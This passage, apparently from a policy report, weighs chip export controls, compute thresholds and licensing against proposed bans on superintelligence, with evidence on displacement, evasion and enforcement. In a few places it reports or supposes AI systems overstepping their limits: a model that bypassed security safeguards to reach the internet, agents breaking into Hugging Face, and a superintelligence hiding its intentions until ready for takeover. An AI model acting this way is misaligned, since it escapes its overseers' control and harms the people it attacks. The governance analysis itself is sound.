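Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restrictions can move AI activity out of sight. He expects that if people lose access to a model and have no supervised alternative, some will use unofficial channels, some will depend more on foreign cloud companies, and some will turn to providers outside Western regulation. *AI Export Controls Need A Touch-Up, Not An Overhaul* (Hoefer, 2025) makes a similar prediction about export controls.

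Gomes's evidence is suggestive at best. He cites an American case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, which shows that some buyers evaded the controls, but not whether the controls reduced the total number of chips reaching restricted buyers. He also cites the growth of Hugging Face to more than two million models, but it would probably have grown without any restrictions. Finally, he cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. That survey is about company rules, and it counts suspicions as well as evidence.

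Better evidence comes from Italy, whose data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compares software developers there with developers in Austria and France. In the first two working days after the block, Italian developers who belonged to an organisation were about half as likely as usual to release a new version of their software. Their output then recovered. Searches for VPNs rose, and so did the use of Tor, a network that hides its users' locations.

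The drop of one half is less certain than it sounds. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no clear effect on three other measures of the same developers' work, or on developers who listed no organisation. A later study, *Beyond Code* (2025), estimated that productivity fell by only 8.7%. It also found that VPN searches returned to normal after the ban ended. OpenAI could still see what people did on ChatGPT through a VPN, but the Italian authorities had lost track of them.

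Police action against websites that sell cyberattacks has a longer record. These sites charge a few dollars a month to flood a target with traffic until it goes offline. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, studied what happened after police seized 49 web addresses in December 2022, which shut down half of the sites then operating. More than half of the seized sites returned, typically within a day, but their new addresses received 80% to 90% fewer visitors. Attacks worldwide fell by 20% to 40%, for about six weeks at most. A second round of seizures in May 2023 had little effect.

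Most visitors didn't follow the sites to their new addresses, yet the number of attacks soon recovered. Some customers probably moved to sites the police had missed, and the most active attackers may have been the most willing to search for a new site. A government that counted only visits to the seized sites would have greatly overestimated how much it had reduced attacks.

The history of this market also partly supports Gomes. In 2016 a large hacking forum closed its section for these services, and customers scattered across private chat channels. But British police later made use of displacement by setting up fake attack sites before the 2022 seizures, expecting customers who lost their usual supplier to register there. The police then warned those who registered that they were breaking the law, and visited a few at home.

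Displacement can make the remaining activity more dangerous on average even when the total falls. If a government bans a monitored service with 100 users, and 20 move to an unmonitored one and the rest stop, total use falls by 80%. Those 20 are likely to be the most determined, and the provider can no longer cut them off. Whether the ban helped depends on what they were doing and whether the monitoring had been catching it. Gomes doesn't measure either, so he can't show that the loss of oversight outweighs the reduction in use.

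Gomes expects less activity to move out of sight if restrictions come with a supervised alternative, such as subsidised access to monitored cloud computing. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a similar approach for open-weight models, in which access depends on the risks found in testing. These alternatives would appeal to a university that needs a capable model for research, but not to the small criminal group. Gomes accepts that people who want to avoid oversight will still go elsewhere.

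Gomes would instead keep open-weight models widely available and build security modules into AI chips so that regulators could verify large training runs. He concedes that older chips without these modules would remain in use for years.

Fear of future restrictions can also cause displacement. Thorbecke reports in *Anthropic’s retreat is a win for Chinese open-source AI* that after the Fable 5 shutdown, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called on his country to "build out and diversify". Doing so would reduce American influence over Canadian users, but his speech isn't evidence that anybody has switched.

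### When one control helps another

One control can also reveal activity that another is meant to catch. Suppose sales records show that a data centre in Malaysia has bought 5,000 H100s, but its customer records account for only 2,500. Officials would then know to ask whether the rest are idle, rented to someone else or no longer there. Journalists raised a similar question about Megaspeed by comparing its imports with the chips Nvidia found at its sites.

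Cloud billing records could help enforce compute thresholds in the same way. A developer that rents 5,000 H100s for 60 days has enough computing power to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If it tells the European Commission that its model took half as much, the Commission could ask what the rest was used for. There may be an innocent explanation, such as failed experiments.

However, BIS collects reports on chip sales while the European Commission receives notices about large models, so these checks require the two to cooperate. The monthly sales reports also cover only American companies' chips in five countries.

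Data centres in Malaysia may soon provide another source of information, because they will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A front company can forge ownership papers more easily than it can hide its electricity use, so a site that declared only 1,000 H100s but used ten megawatts, enough for several thousand, would stand out.

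When controls share a record, they can all repeat its mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes this problem in software security, where similar AI models that write, defend and test a program tend to miss the same flaws. A data centre that accepts the chip seller's word on who owns a customer no longer provides an independent check. It should investigate the customer separately and compare its findings with the seller's records to find discrepancies.

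### Who bears the cost

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it takes a larger share of a small organisation's budget. Studies of the GDPR provide the best measurements. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites one study that found a 2.1% fall in technology companies' profits. Another found that companies stored 26% less data, but that their production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%, because data is a small part of those costs. Studies more consistently find that small companies bore most of the burden and large ones gained market share.

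*Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review, reports that as websites cut back on outside suppliers of services such as advertising and analytics, concentration among those suppliers rose by 17%. Facebook and Google were among the main beneficiaries.

In business interviews reported in *It may be a pain in the backside but* (2021), however, one small company said its only cost was a "minimal" fee to the British regulator, while a larger one estimated that data protection took 15% of its legal budget. Small companies may sometimes pay less because they do less to comply. The systematic review cites a study of 15 British start-ups whose efforts to comply were often misdirected.

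For AI, the burden on a small organisation depends on which stages exempt it. The laws on large training runs and the limit on rented chips mostly don't apply to small developers and customers. But the new export rules cover even a Thai university's order for a few advanced chips, and the AI Act's duties on AI used in hiring cover small companies too.

The EU tries to offset some of this. According to *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), the AI Act gives small firms training, standard templates, a direct line to the authorities and priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can test products under official supervision. Others have built online tools that developers can use to find out which duties apply to them, and *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) examines how well these tools cover the law. Such help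 makes it cheaper to find out what the law requires, but firms still have to do the testing and keep the records.

Controls can also burden people they were never meant to affect. *Claude Fable 5 curbs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic built restrictions into Fable 5 to keep out Chinese laboratories, but Western researchers complained most fiercely and the company partly backed down. Limits on Chinese open-weight models could also hurt cybersecurity defenders. Punto Informatico's *Modelli AI cinesi sempre più potenti* reports that when Hugging Face investigated a cyberattack by an AI agent, it used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to analyse the logs after expensive closed models had failed.

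Poorer countries depend more on foreign chips and models than rich ones do. Gomes cites a count in which only 39 countries had public cloud data centres, and 30 of those countries had centres offering the kind of chips used for AI. The United States and China had 49 of the cloud regions with such chips, and the rest of the world had 52. A hospital in a country with no such region can use a hosted model, which a foreign government may be able to switch off, or run a small open-weight model on an ordinary server. Restrictions on open-weight models would take away the second option, while chip controls would make it harder for the country to build its own data centre.

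Large companies may welcome rules that burden their competitors more. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export-Control the Future* argues that American debates about AI often conflate national security with protecting established companies. A large developer's support for a rule is a reason to check whether the rule burdens smaller rivals without making anyone safer, though that support doesn't make the rule wrong.

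Exempting small buyers reduces the unfairness but creates another route for evasion. Under the AI Diffusion Rule's exemption of about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer, ten successful front companies could have collected 17,000. A limit of 100 chips would still have covered a Thai university's order but would have held the ten front companies to 1,000.

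## What an outright prohibition would involve

The controls described so far leave some lawful way to proceed, at least on paper, while a prohibition leaves none. How much it stops depends on what lawmakers forbid. They can forbid a capability, such as the ability to overpower a government, or an activity, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computation. They can also forbid a product or use, such as an app that makes fake nude pictures of real people.

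Governments have banned some AI products and uses, but bans on capabilities and large training runs are still proposals. Most of these proposals aim to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known call for such a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. Its signatories want governments to forbid the development of superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead.

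More than 70,000 people have signed the Statement. Andrea Miotti, head of the campaign group ControlAI, writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that they include Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that 64% agreed with the Statement and 5% supported the status quo in the organisers' own polling.

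The signatories don't specify who would decide whether scientists agreed, or how to measure public support. If only half of the leading researchers considered a method safe, the ban would presumably stay. A large enough minority of scientists could therefore keep it in place indefinitely.

### Why an outcome is hard to ban

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar published *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of a bill that would ban superintelligence, defined as any system that can "match or exceed" human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". OpenAI released its model Astra the same day, and the company's president said it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If that wording had been law, a prosecutor could have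 argued that Astra was illegal.

The two lawmakers used a narrower definition when they unveiled the bill on 23 September. That definition, quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, covers an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity. On 22 September, President Trump had said that US government documents would replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". If they do, a law banning superintelligence will need an especially clear definition.

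ControlAI drafted a bill to ban superintelligence in the United Kingdom, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September 2026. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills introduced by individual MPs very rarely become law. Under ControlAI's draft of the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a system counts as superintelligence if it can seriously damage national security because it can defeat or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

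A court would struggle to apply any of these definitions before something went wrong. Nobody can safely test whether a model could defeat the British army, and developers can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. A developer could honestly deny that its next model would be superintelligent and be wrong. By the time the evidence was clear, the model might be able to stop the police from enforcing the law, since that ability is part of the British definition.

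Defining superintelligence by outcome has the advantage that the definition applies however a developer builds the system. It covers a system built with a new method that needs hardly any chips, without also covering large but harmless models.

Lawmakers who want to act earlier need a proxy that officials can measure before the dangerous system exists. ControlAI's draft has several. It would make cloud companies and other large suppliers of compute record their customers' identities. It also lists four skills as warning signs: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology such as weapons, each without meaningful human direction. If a developer's work materially improved one of these skills, a court would presume a substantial risk of superintelligence. That presumption could apply to a company whose model got better at finding security flaws, even if the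 company sold it only to defenders.

The draft would also make it a crime to automate AI research, with a maximum penalty of life in prison, the same as for building superintelligence. Berliner Zeitung's *Wettlauf zur Superintelligenz* reports that AI now writes over 80% of the software at Anthropic. Much of that work might remain legal, because the offence requires that the AI choose goals, designs or methods that no person approved in advance. Prosecutors would have to find out whether a person or an AI system made each decision in a joint project.

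Training compute is easier to measure than any of these, though it is a poor guide to what a model can do.

### The draft international agreement

The most detailed proposal for a compute-based ban comes from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text with numerical limits, which the team calls its best guesses.

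| Training run | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| More than 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Forbidden |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval in advance and uses only methods on an approved list |
| Less than 10^22 FLOP | Free |

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took about 38 times as much computation as the draft would allow. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. People could keep using these models, since nobody can recall public weights, but developers could no longer improve them with large amounts of further training.

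For runs in the middle band, the developer would have to show officials all its code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector would be at the site, and both would have to approve the run in writing. Training a model with 7 billion weights on 2.4 trillion tokens takes about 10^23 FLOP, which puts it in this band. An American or Chinese start-up that wanted to train one would therefore need the consent of an official from the other country.

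The treaty's technical body could also permit larger runs for purposes it considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars, unless the United States or China objected. The draft therefore combines a prohibition with a licensing system. Scher and colleagues expect the restrictions to last until researchers know how to control superintelligence, which may take decades.

Like any fixed cap, the limit would weaken as algorithms improved. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, then after a little over six years a training run at the limit could match one that takes 10^27 FLOP today. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

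For this reason they would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, though they concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

That part of the agreement would be the hardest to defend in an American court. In *Governing AI R&D* (2025), Mark and Scher argue that the US Constitution's free-speech protections probably don't cover model weights but do cover academic research. A law that let officials classify AI research and stop its publication would be presumptively unconstitutional, and the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They expect courts to be more tolerant of a system that requires developers to get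 approval before training or releasing a model, but say Congress would have to pass a new law first.

### Aguirre's higher caps

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposes much higher limits in "How to not build AGI", a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*. He would cap the total computation that goes into a model at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the limit in MIRI's draft. On the assumptions used earlier, Mistral's 3,800 chips would reach MIRI's limit in about three and a half days and Aguirre's in about nine years.

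Aguirre would also limit how fast an AI system can run, to 10^20 FLOP a second, about the full speed of 100,000 H100s. At 2 FLOP per weight per token, a model with 400 billion weights could still produce 125 million tokens a second. An ordinary conversation uses far less than this limit, but a very large group of copies working together as one system could reach it. Developers would have to report models above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP a second.

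Aguirre's cap on training is ten times the American states' threshold. A developer just at that threshold would reach the cap 17 months later if its training compute grew fivefold a year. He intends the caps as a backstop against runaway superintelligence and doubts that they would prevent less extreme but still dangerous systems unless the caps were set quite low. For those systems he proposes licensing and strict liability, under which developers pay for harm even if they weren't careless. He admits that better algorithms may make a lower cap necessary, and that faster hardware would bring ever smaller clusters under the rules.

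### Slowing down without a ban

Many employees of the largest AI companies have asked for something milder than prohibition. In a letter published on 28 July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", they called on the US government to work with other countries on tools that could slow AI development if necessary. By early August the letter had 1,376 signatures, according to Berliner Zeitung.

In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The essay proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally, the news agency ANI reported. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its competitors did.

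Neither the letter nor the essay would make any model illegal. If developers agreed to slow down so that their compute took four years to grow as much as it now does in two, a model due in 2028 would arrive in 2030. Under a ban, it would not arrive until somebody lifted the ban. Miotti objects that slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction. That is too strong, because researchers might use the two extra years to make the model safer, though a slower pace would not guarantee that they succeed. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, was more welcoming when world leaders at the United Nations called for pacing, though he said the situation required practical solutions.

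Sanders and Casar's bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, companies would need federal approval before deploying advanced systems. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill has little chance of passing in the present Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

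Sanders earlier introduced a bill to stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed AI legislation (Gizmodo, *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill to Pause AI Data Center Construction*). The bill would freeze American capacity but leave developers free to train on the chips they already had or to build abroad.

### Finding and watching the chips

Some AI executives say they would accept a pause if their rivals did. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support one if he knew that other companies and countries had also paused, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. To know that, he would need a way to find out what other developers were using their chips for.

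Under MIRI's draft, each country would have 120 days to find every group of connected chips more powerful than 16 H100s and move it to a site that inspectors can visit. Governments would update their lists every 90 days, give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and count broken chips as working ones until inspectors had approved their destruction. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. The American limit on renting chips to Chinese companies is about 47 times higher than the draft's threshold.

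Scher and colleagues chose such a low number to make illegal training on unmonitored chips too slow to be worthwhile. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But 1,000 H100s would take only a month, so even a small hidden data centre could be used to break the ban.

Officials would need far better records of chips than they have now. The number of chips smuggled into China is uncertain by a factor of more than five. The 50,000 chips that Nvidia couldn't find at Megaspeed's sites could reach the limit in about 14 hours if someone connected them in one place.

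*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion, argues that export controls and tests before release fall far short of what the threat requires. A treaty would still depend on much of the same information and many of the same powers as these measures.

| Task | Existing control that would help | What a ban would add |
|---|---|---|
| Track new chips | Export licences and monthly sales reports | Records of domestic sales, including those in the United States and China |
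| Find older chips | Customs data, smuggling investigations and checks on power use | A complete inventory, with inspections |
| See what chips are doing | Customer checks and billing records | Inspectors with physical access to the chips |
| Check the size of a training run | Developers' own estimates under EU and American state laws | Access to code and data before training starts |
| Stop a violation | Fines, blacklists and refusals to export chips | Orders to halt, and action against countries that refuse |

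Aguirre and MIRI's team disagree about how intrusive this has to be. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre expects verification to need the cooperation of only a handful of large companies, because the supply chain is concentrated. He would build the controls into the chips. A chip could connect only to chips on an approved list, or stop after a set amount of work until a regulator renewed its permission. He says current chips already have the hardware for a first version.

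Scher and colleagues consider such methods immature. An owner could decline to install new software, and officials who didn't know where the chip was could do little about it. So they would start by putting inspectors in data centres and rely more on the chips' own controls as the technology improved. Their caution seems justified. Built-in controls are as unproven against a determined owner as the location checks described earlier, and here the owner might be a government.

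Inspectors would also see information that companies and governments want to keep secret. The draft forbids them from removing data or storage devices, but a skilled engineer who reads a rival's training code can remember what is in it.

### Responding to a breach

A single country can enforce a ban at home with ordinary criminal law. ControlAI's draft would let British inspectors enter business premises and test AI systems, and let ministers order a company to stop an activity. A company that built superintelligence could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. Sobel and ControlAI have also proposed a last-resort power to shut down British data centres in an emergency (*UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*). Neither measure would stop a developer working entirely abroad.

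Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, which fits the gap between American and Chinese models described earlier. If both countries stopped but others didn't, they expect the next developer would catch up within a couple of years.

The draft agreement would deny chips and manufacturing equipment to countries that refused to join. Members could respond to a violation with diplomacy and economic sanctions, then disrupt the project by any other means they had, which could include sabotage or military attack. A government would therefore have to decide whether to risk a war over a data centre. Members would at least find it easier to agree that a project had exceeded a compute limit than that a model was superintelligent.

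Other countries might have little time to respond if a government abandoned the prohibition. The draft agreement lets countries keep their chips, so a government could expel the inspectors and start training immediately. With 100,000 H100s, it would reach 10^24 FLOP in seven hours and 10^26 in about a month. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could extend the delay to a decade or more, according to Scher and colleagues, but would also deprive people of the AI services they already use.

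The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members and has probably limited the number of nuclear states. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built weapons, and North Korea left the treaty and built them too. Scher and colleagues believe that even one such failure with superintelligence could be fatal, so their proposed agreement would have to work better than the treaty it is mainly based on.

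### Bans already in force

Existing bans are much narrower. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has prohibited several practices:

- manipulating people with AI in ways likely to cause them significant harm
- scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment
- predicting whether someone will commit a crime from profiling alone
- collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases
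- inferring employees' or students' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons

The act also bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as searching for a missing person. Officers normally need authorisation from a court or independent authority for each use, so this ban works more like a licensing rule.

The EU's ban on AI-made intimate imagery applies from 2 December 2026, so it has no compliance record yet. It gives regulators a clear case against a company that openly sells an app for undressing people in photographs. It will do less to stop people who already have a suitable image model on their own computers, such as those who saved copies before Civitai deleted the models.

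Compliance with the older bans is hard to observe. Regulators may never learn that an employer is analysing its staff's emotions, so a small number of fines would not show that employers obey. A foreign company can resist enforcement even when regulators know what it does. Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of faces from the internet, and several European authorities fined it under privacy law before the AI Act's ban began. When the Dutch authority added a €30.5 million fine in 2024, it said the earlier fines didn't seem to have changed the company's behaviour.

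Developers of popular chatbots have more to lose from a national block. Italy let ChatGPT return in April 2023, about four weeks after blocking it, once OpenAI gave users more information and more control over their data. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked xAI's chatbot Grok in January 2026 because people were using it to make sexualised images of real women and children. Both countries restored access within weeks, after the company promised better safeguards.

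Users have been harder to control than companies, as the rise in VPN searches during Italy's ChatGPT block suggests. In January 2025 the Italian authority also ordered a block on DeepSeek's chatbot, but anyone could still download the underlying model's weights or use the model through another provider. South Korea stopped new downloads of DeepSeek's app for about two months that spring, but people who already had it could keep using it.

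## Layered controls and prohibition compared

A prohibition on large training runs would stop a visible company more reliably than the controls now in force, but officials would find mistakes in the prohibition harder to correct. The table compares the combined effect of the controls described so far with that of a hypothetical ban on training above a compute limit, enforced by both the United States and China.

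| Test | Layered controls | Ban on large training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Determined state | Pays more, smuggles or builds its own chips, and loses months | Loses foreign suppliers, but can refuse to join or can withdraw |
| Large firm | Complies and mostly keeps its schedule | Has to stop, because it is easy to find and has much to lose |
| Casual users | Many give up at a small obstacle | Keep today's models but get few better ones |
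| Mistaken refusal | The applicant can change its plans and reapply | No remedy until lawmakers raise the limit |
| Mistaken permission | A real risk, since officials judge each case on weak tests | Rare above the limit, but smaller dangerous runs remain legal |
| Adjustment and reversal | Officials can change most rules within months | Needs a new law or a treaty amendment |
| Information gained | Applications, sales reports and customer records | Whatever inspectors find |
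| Enforcement burden | Many reviews, shared with suppliers | Few decisions, but a nearly complete inventory of chips |
| Political durability | Easy to adopt and easy to drop | Hard to adopt and hard to repeal |

Licensing does better in the information row than one might expect. Companies that want permission have to apply for it, and officials learn from the applications who is planning what. Under prohibition nobody applies, so officials have to find large projects by inspection.

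An agency that can easily adjust its controls can also easily abandon them. In November 2026, BIS reversed its long-standing advice on cloud computing and repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, both without a vote in Congress.

A statutory ban would be harder to undo. Landes writes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that only a new law could lift the permanent ban on superintelligence that Sanders and Casar propose. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, but to pass such a ban they would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber. A later administration could still decline to enforce the law, as BIS did with the Diffusion Rule.

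Restrictions may last longer when voters feel the problem themselves. Landes reports that about 45 local measures on data centres were on the ballot in November and that about 33 restrictive ones passed. Voters were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, so the results are weak evidence of whether they would support a ban on superintelligence.

### Mistaken refusals and mistaken permissions

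Suppose developers propose 100 large training runs in a year, one of which would cause a disaster, and blocking a harmless run costs $1 billion. Under a licensing system, officials who review each application have a 90% chance of catching the dangerous run and wrongly refuse 5% of the harmless ones. The expected cost of licensing is then about $5 billion in lost projects, plus a tenth of the cost of the disaster. A perfectly enforced ban prevents the disaster and costs $99 billion.

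On these invented figures, the ban is better if the disaster would cost more than about $940 billion. If the dangerous run goes ahead one time in 20 despite the ban, the break-even point doubles to about $1.9 trillion.

For a loss as large as human extinction, the calculation favours a ban even if the chance of disaster is tiny. Opponents can reply that the chance is too speculative to use in this way, or that a ban could itself cause a catastrophe. The second reply is harder to dismiss, because it means that a ban also risks a very large loss.

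### Choosing between a limit and a charge

Economists have studied a similar choice between fixing a quantity and setting a price. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) shows that the two give the same result if the government knows everything, because for any limit, some charge would lead firms to the same quantity. The results differ when the government is unsure of firms' costs.

To apply his model to AI, let q be restraint, meaning the training compute that developers give up. Restraint has a benefit B(q), the harm it prevents, and a cost C(q). Each further unit costs more than the last, at a rate C″, and prevents less harm than the last, so the corresponding rate for benefits, B″, is negative. The government's estimate of the marginal cost has an error with variance σ². The expected advantage of a charge over a limit is then:

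Δ = σ²(C″ + B″) / (2C″²)

Under a charge, a developer reduces its restraint by a/C″ if its marginal cost is higher than expected by an amount a. This saves money when restraint is expensive, by σ²/(2C″) on average. But the government can no longer predict how much restraint it will get, which reduces the benefits by an average of σ²|B″|/(2C″²). Subtracting this loss from the saving gives the formula.

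Suppose the marginal cost of restraint rises by $2 million with each unit of 10^25 FLOP, and the government's estimate of that marginal cost is typically wrong by $10 million. A charge then misses the intended restraint by five units. The charge is still better than a limit by $12.5 million if the marginal benefit of restraint falls by $1 million per unit, but the limit is better by $100 million if the marginal benefit falls by $10 million per unit.

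A limit therefore does better when harm rises steeply past some level, and a charge does better when the cost of restraint rises more steeply than the harm. Uncertainty about costs makes whichever advantage exists larger. Uncertainty about the harm doesn't appear in the formula because, in Weitzman's approximation, it hurts both methods equally.

Not knowing where the danger begins can weaken the case for a limit. If a disaster could become possible anywhere between 10^26 and 10^28 FLOP, the expected harm rises gradually over that range instead of jumping at one point. A cautious government might still want a low limit, but it could set a high charge instead.

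The result changes if the costs and benefits of restraint rise together, as they probably do in AI. A new training method that makes large runs more profitable may also make them more dangerous. Developers facing a charge would then hold back least when large runs were most dangerous. Weitzman shows that such a correlation favours a limit. He also warns that charges can go disastrously wrong in more situations than limits can. He says a government that needs a certain number of aircraft for an emergency rescue should order them, because it may get too few if it only offers a price.

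Charges work better when many firms face different costs, because those that can cut back cheaply do most of the cutting. The thousands of companies that put AI into products fit this description better than the handful of frontier developers, who buy similar chips and face similar costs.

The government also has to choose what to tax. *Position* (2026), which favours taxing the tokens a model produces, objects to a tax on FLOP because a company that found a way to produce the same text with half the computation would pay half the tax. But a tax on tokens would raise nothing from a model before it had customers, even if the model was already dangerous.

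Regulators could also let developers trade their training compute allowances, as many countries do with pollution permits. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* finds that fixed limits can be more efficient than tradable ones if the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes. Ten training runs of 10^25 FLOP are a poor substitute for one of 10^26. If ten developers sold their allowances to an eleventh, the total would stay the same, but the buyer could train a far more capable model than any of the sellers could have.

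### Harm from many users and harm from one developer

Some harms grow with the number of people who use a model. If 100,000 people make fake nude pictures and a control discourages 80,000 of them, the number of victims should fall by roughly 80%, or by less if the remaining users are the most active. Each user who gives up reduces the harm by a similar amount, so a control is useful even if some people get around it. Weitzman's formula favours a charge when harm rises steadily like this, and friction works much like a charge.

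Discouraging most developers may not be enough to prevent a catastrophe that a single developer could cause. If friction drives out eight of ten companies, the two that remain are probably the richest and the closest to building a dangerous system.

Suppose developers have a 10% chance each year of causing an irreversible catastrophe, and controls halve it to 5%. Over ten years, the controls reduce the total risk from 65% to 40%. Over thirty years, they reduce it only from 96% to 79%. If researchers learn to prevent the catastrophe after ten years, the controls will have helped a great deal, but if they never do, the controls mostly postpone it. An imperfect ban has the same weakness, since even a 1% chance of catastrophe each year adds up to 26% over thirty years.

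How early a government should act also depends on whether it will get a warning. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that governments hate preparing for disasters but react strongly once one has begun, so political effort should be saved for dangers where waiting for the first incident would be too late. On this view, those dangers include a takeover by a superintelligence, because a clever adversary would hide its intentions until it was ready, but not criminal hacking, because governments would respond to the first billions of dollars of damage.

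Biological weapons are harder to classify, because a single group could cause a catastrophe but smaller attacks might give warning first. Astral Codex Ten expects AI to make attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, and expects governments to react to the smaller attacks. It concedes that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there may be no smaller attack to react to.

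In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to ban superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". A policy of reacting to incidents works only if governments react, and no country banned large training runs after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Whether friction binds only the law-abiding

Supporters of open-weight models say that "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". The argument depends on three assumptions: the most dangerous people are willing to break the law, they can get round controls with the money and effort they are prepared to spend, and honest people lose something valuable by obeying. If all three are true, controls weaken defenders without weakening attackers.

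Stout (2026) offers some support for the claim about honest people, arguing in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that open-weight models may be the only affordable way to detect phishing and review security logs on billions of devices. He points out that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, open-sourced the cyber-defence systems from its AI competition for much the same reason.

The best reply is that evasion often needs help from people who obey the law. Anyone can copy a file alone, but a frontier developer needs chipmakers, data centres, lenders and an electricity supplier, most of which have a lot to lose by breaking the law. Criminals who download models also have to wait for somebody else to train them.

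The argument is therefore strong against limits on downloads but weak against limits on chips and large training runs. It is no reason to prefer prohibition, because people who ignore these limits would also ignore a ban.

### Whether anyone uses the time

The case for friction as a way to buy time has three premises:

1. The control delays a dangerous capability.
2. Somebody uses the delay to make the capability less dangerous.
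3. The improvement is worth more than the control costs.

Stout, who opposes most export controls on AI, accepts that they may gain time but says their value depends on how the United States uses that time. He also cites Ernest Liu and three co-authors, who studied an American export rule from 2007 called the "China Rule". The rule reduced imports of the targeted goods in the short term, but the affected Chinese firms and their suppliers then spent more on research and filed more patents in the controlled technologies. That fits the critics' argument that chip controls help Huawei in the long run.

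The second premise is the weakest for American chip controls, since they don't require American developers to use any of their lead to work on safety. Some developers have slowed down voluntarily. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's security and alignment (how reliably it does what people intend). OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after one bypassed security safeguards to reach the internet.

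A developer that pauses in this way loses some of its lead. If compute grows fivefold a year, a rival that continues for six weeks increases its compute by about 20%. Neither company has shown publicly how much safer its models became as a result of pausing.

A supporter of friction could reply that developers aren't the only people who can use the time. Banks and hospitals can fix their software before criminals get a better hacking tool. Closed models are some months ahead of open-weight ones, which gives people that long to prepare for whatever an open-weight model can do. This reply is convincing for dangers that ordinary precautions can reduce, but less so for superintelligence, because nobody knows how long researchers need to make it safe.

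### Whether a ban differs only in degree

A ban would need chip records, customer checks and inspections, so it could be seen as just a stricter version of the present controls. On this view, a government could tighten the controls step by step and decide later how far to go. The argument's premises are that both policies use the same tools and that they otherwise differ only in how hard they make the forbidden activity.

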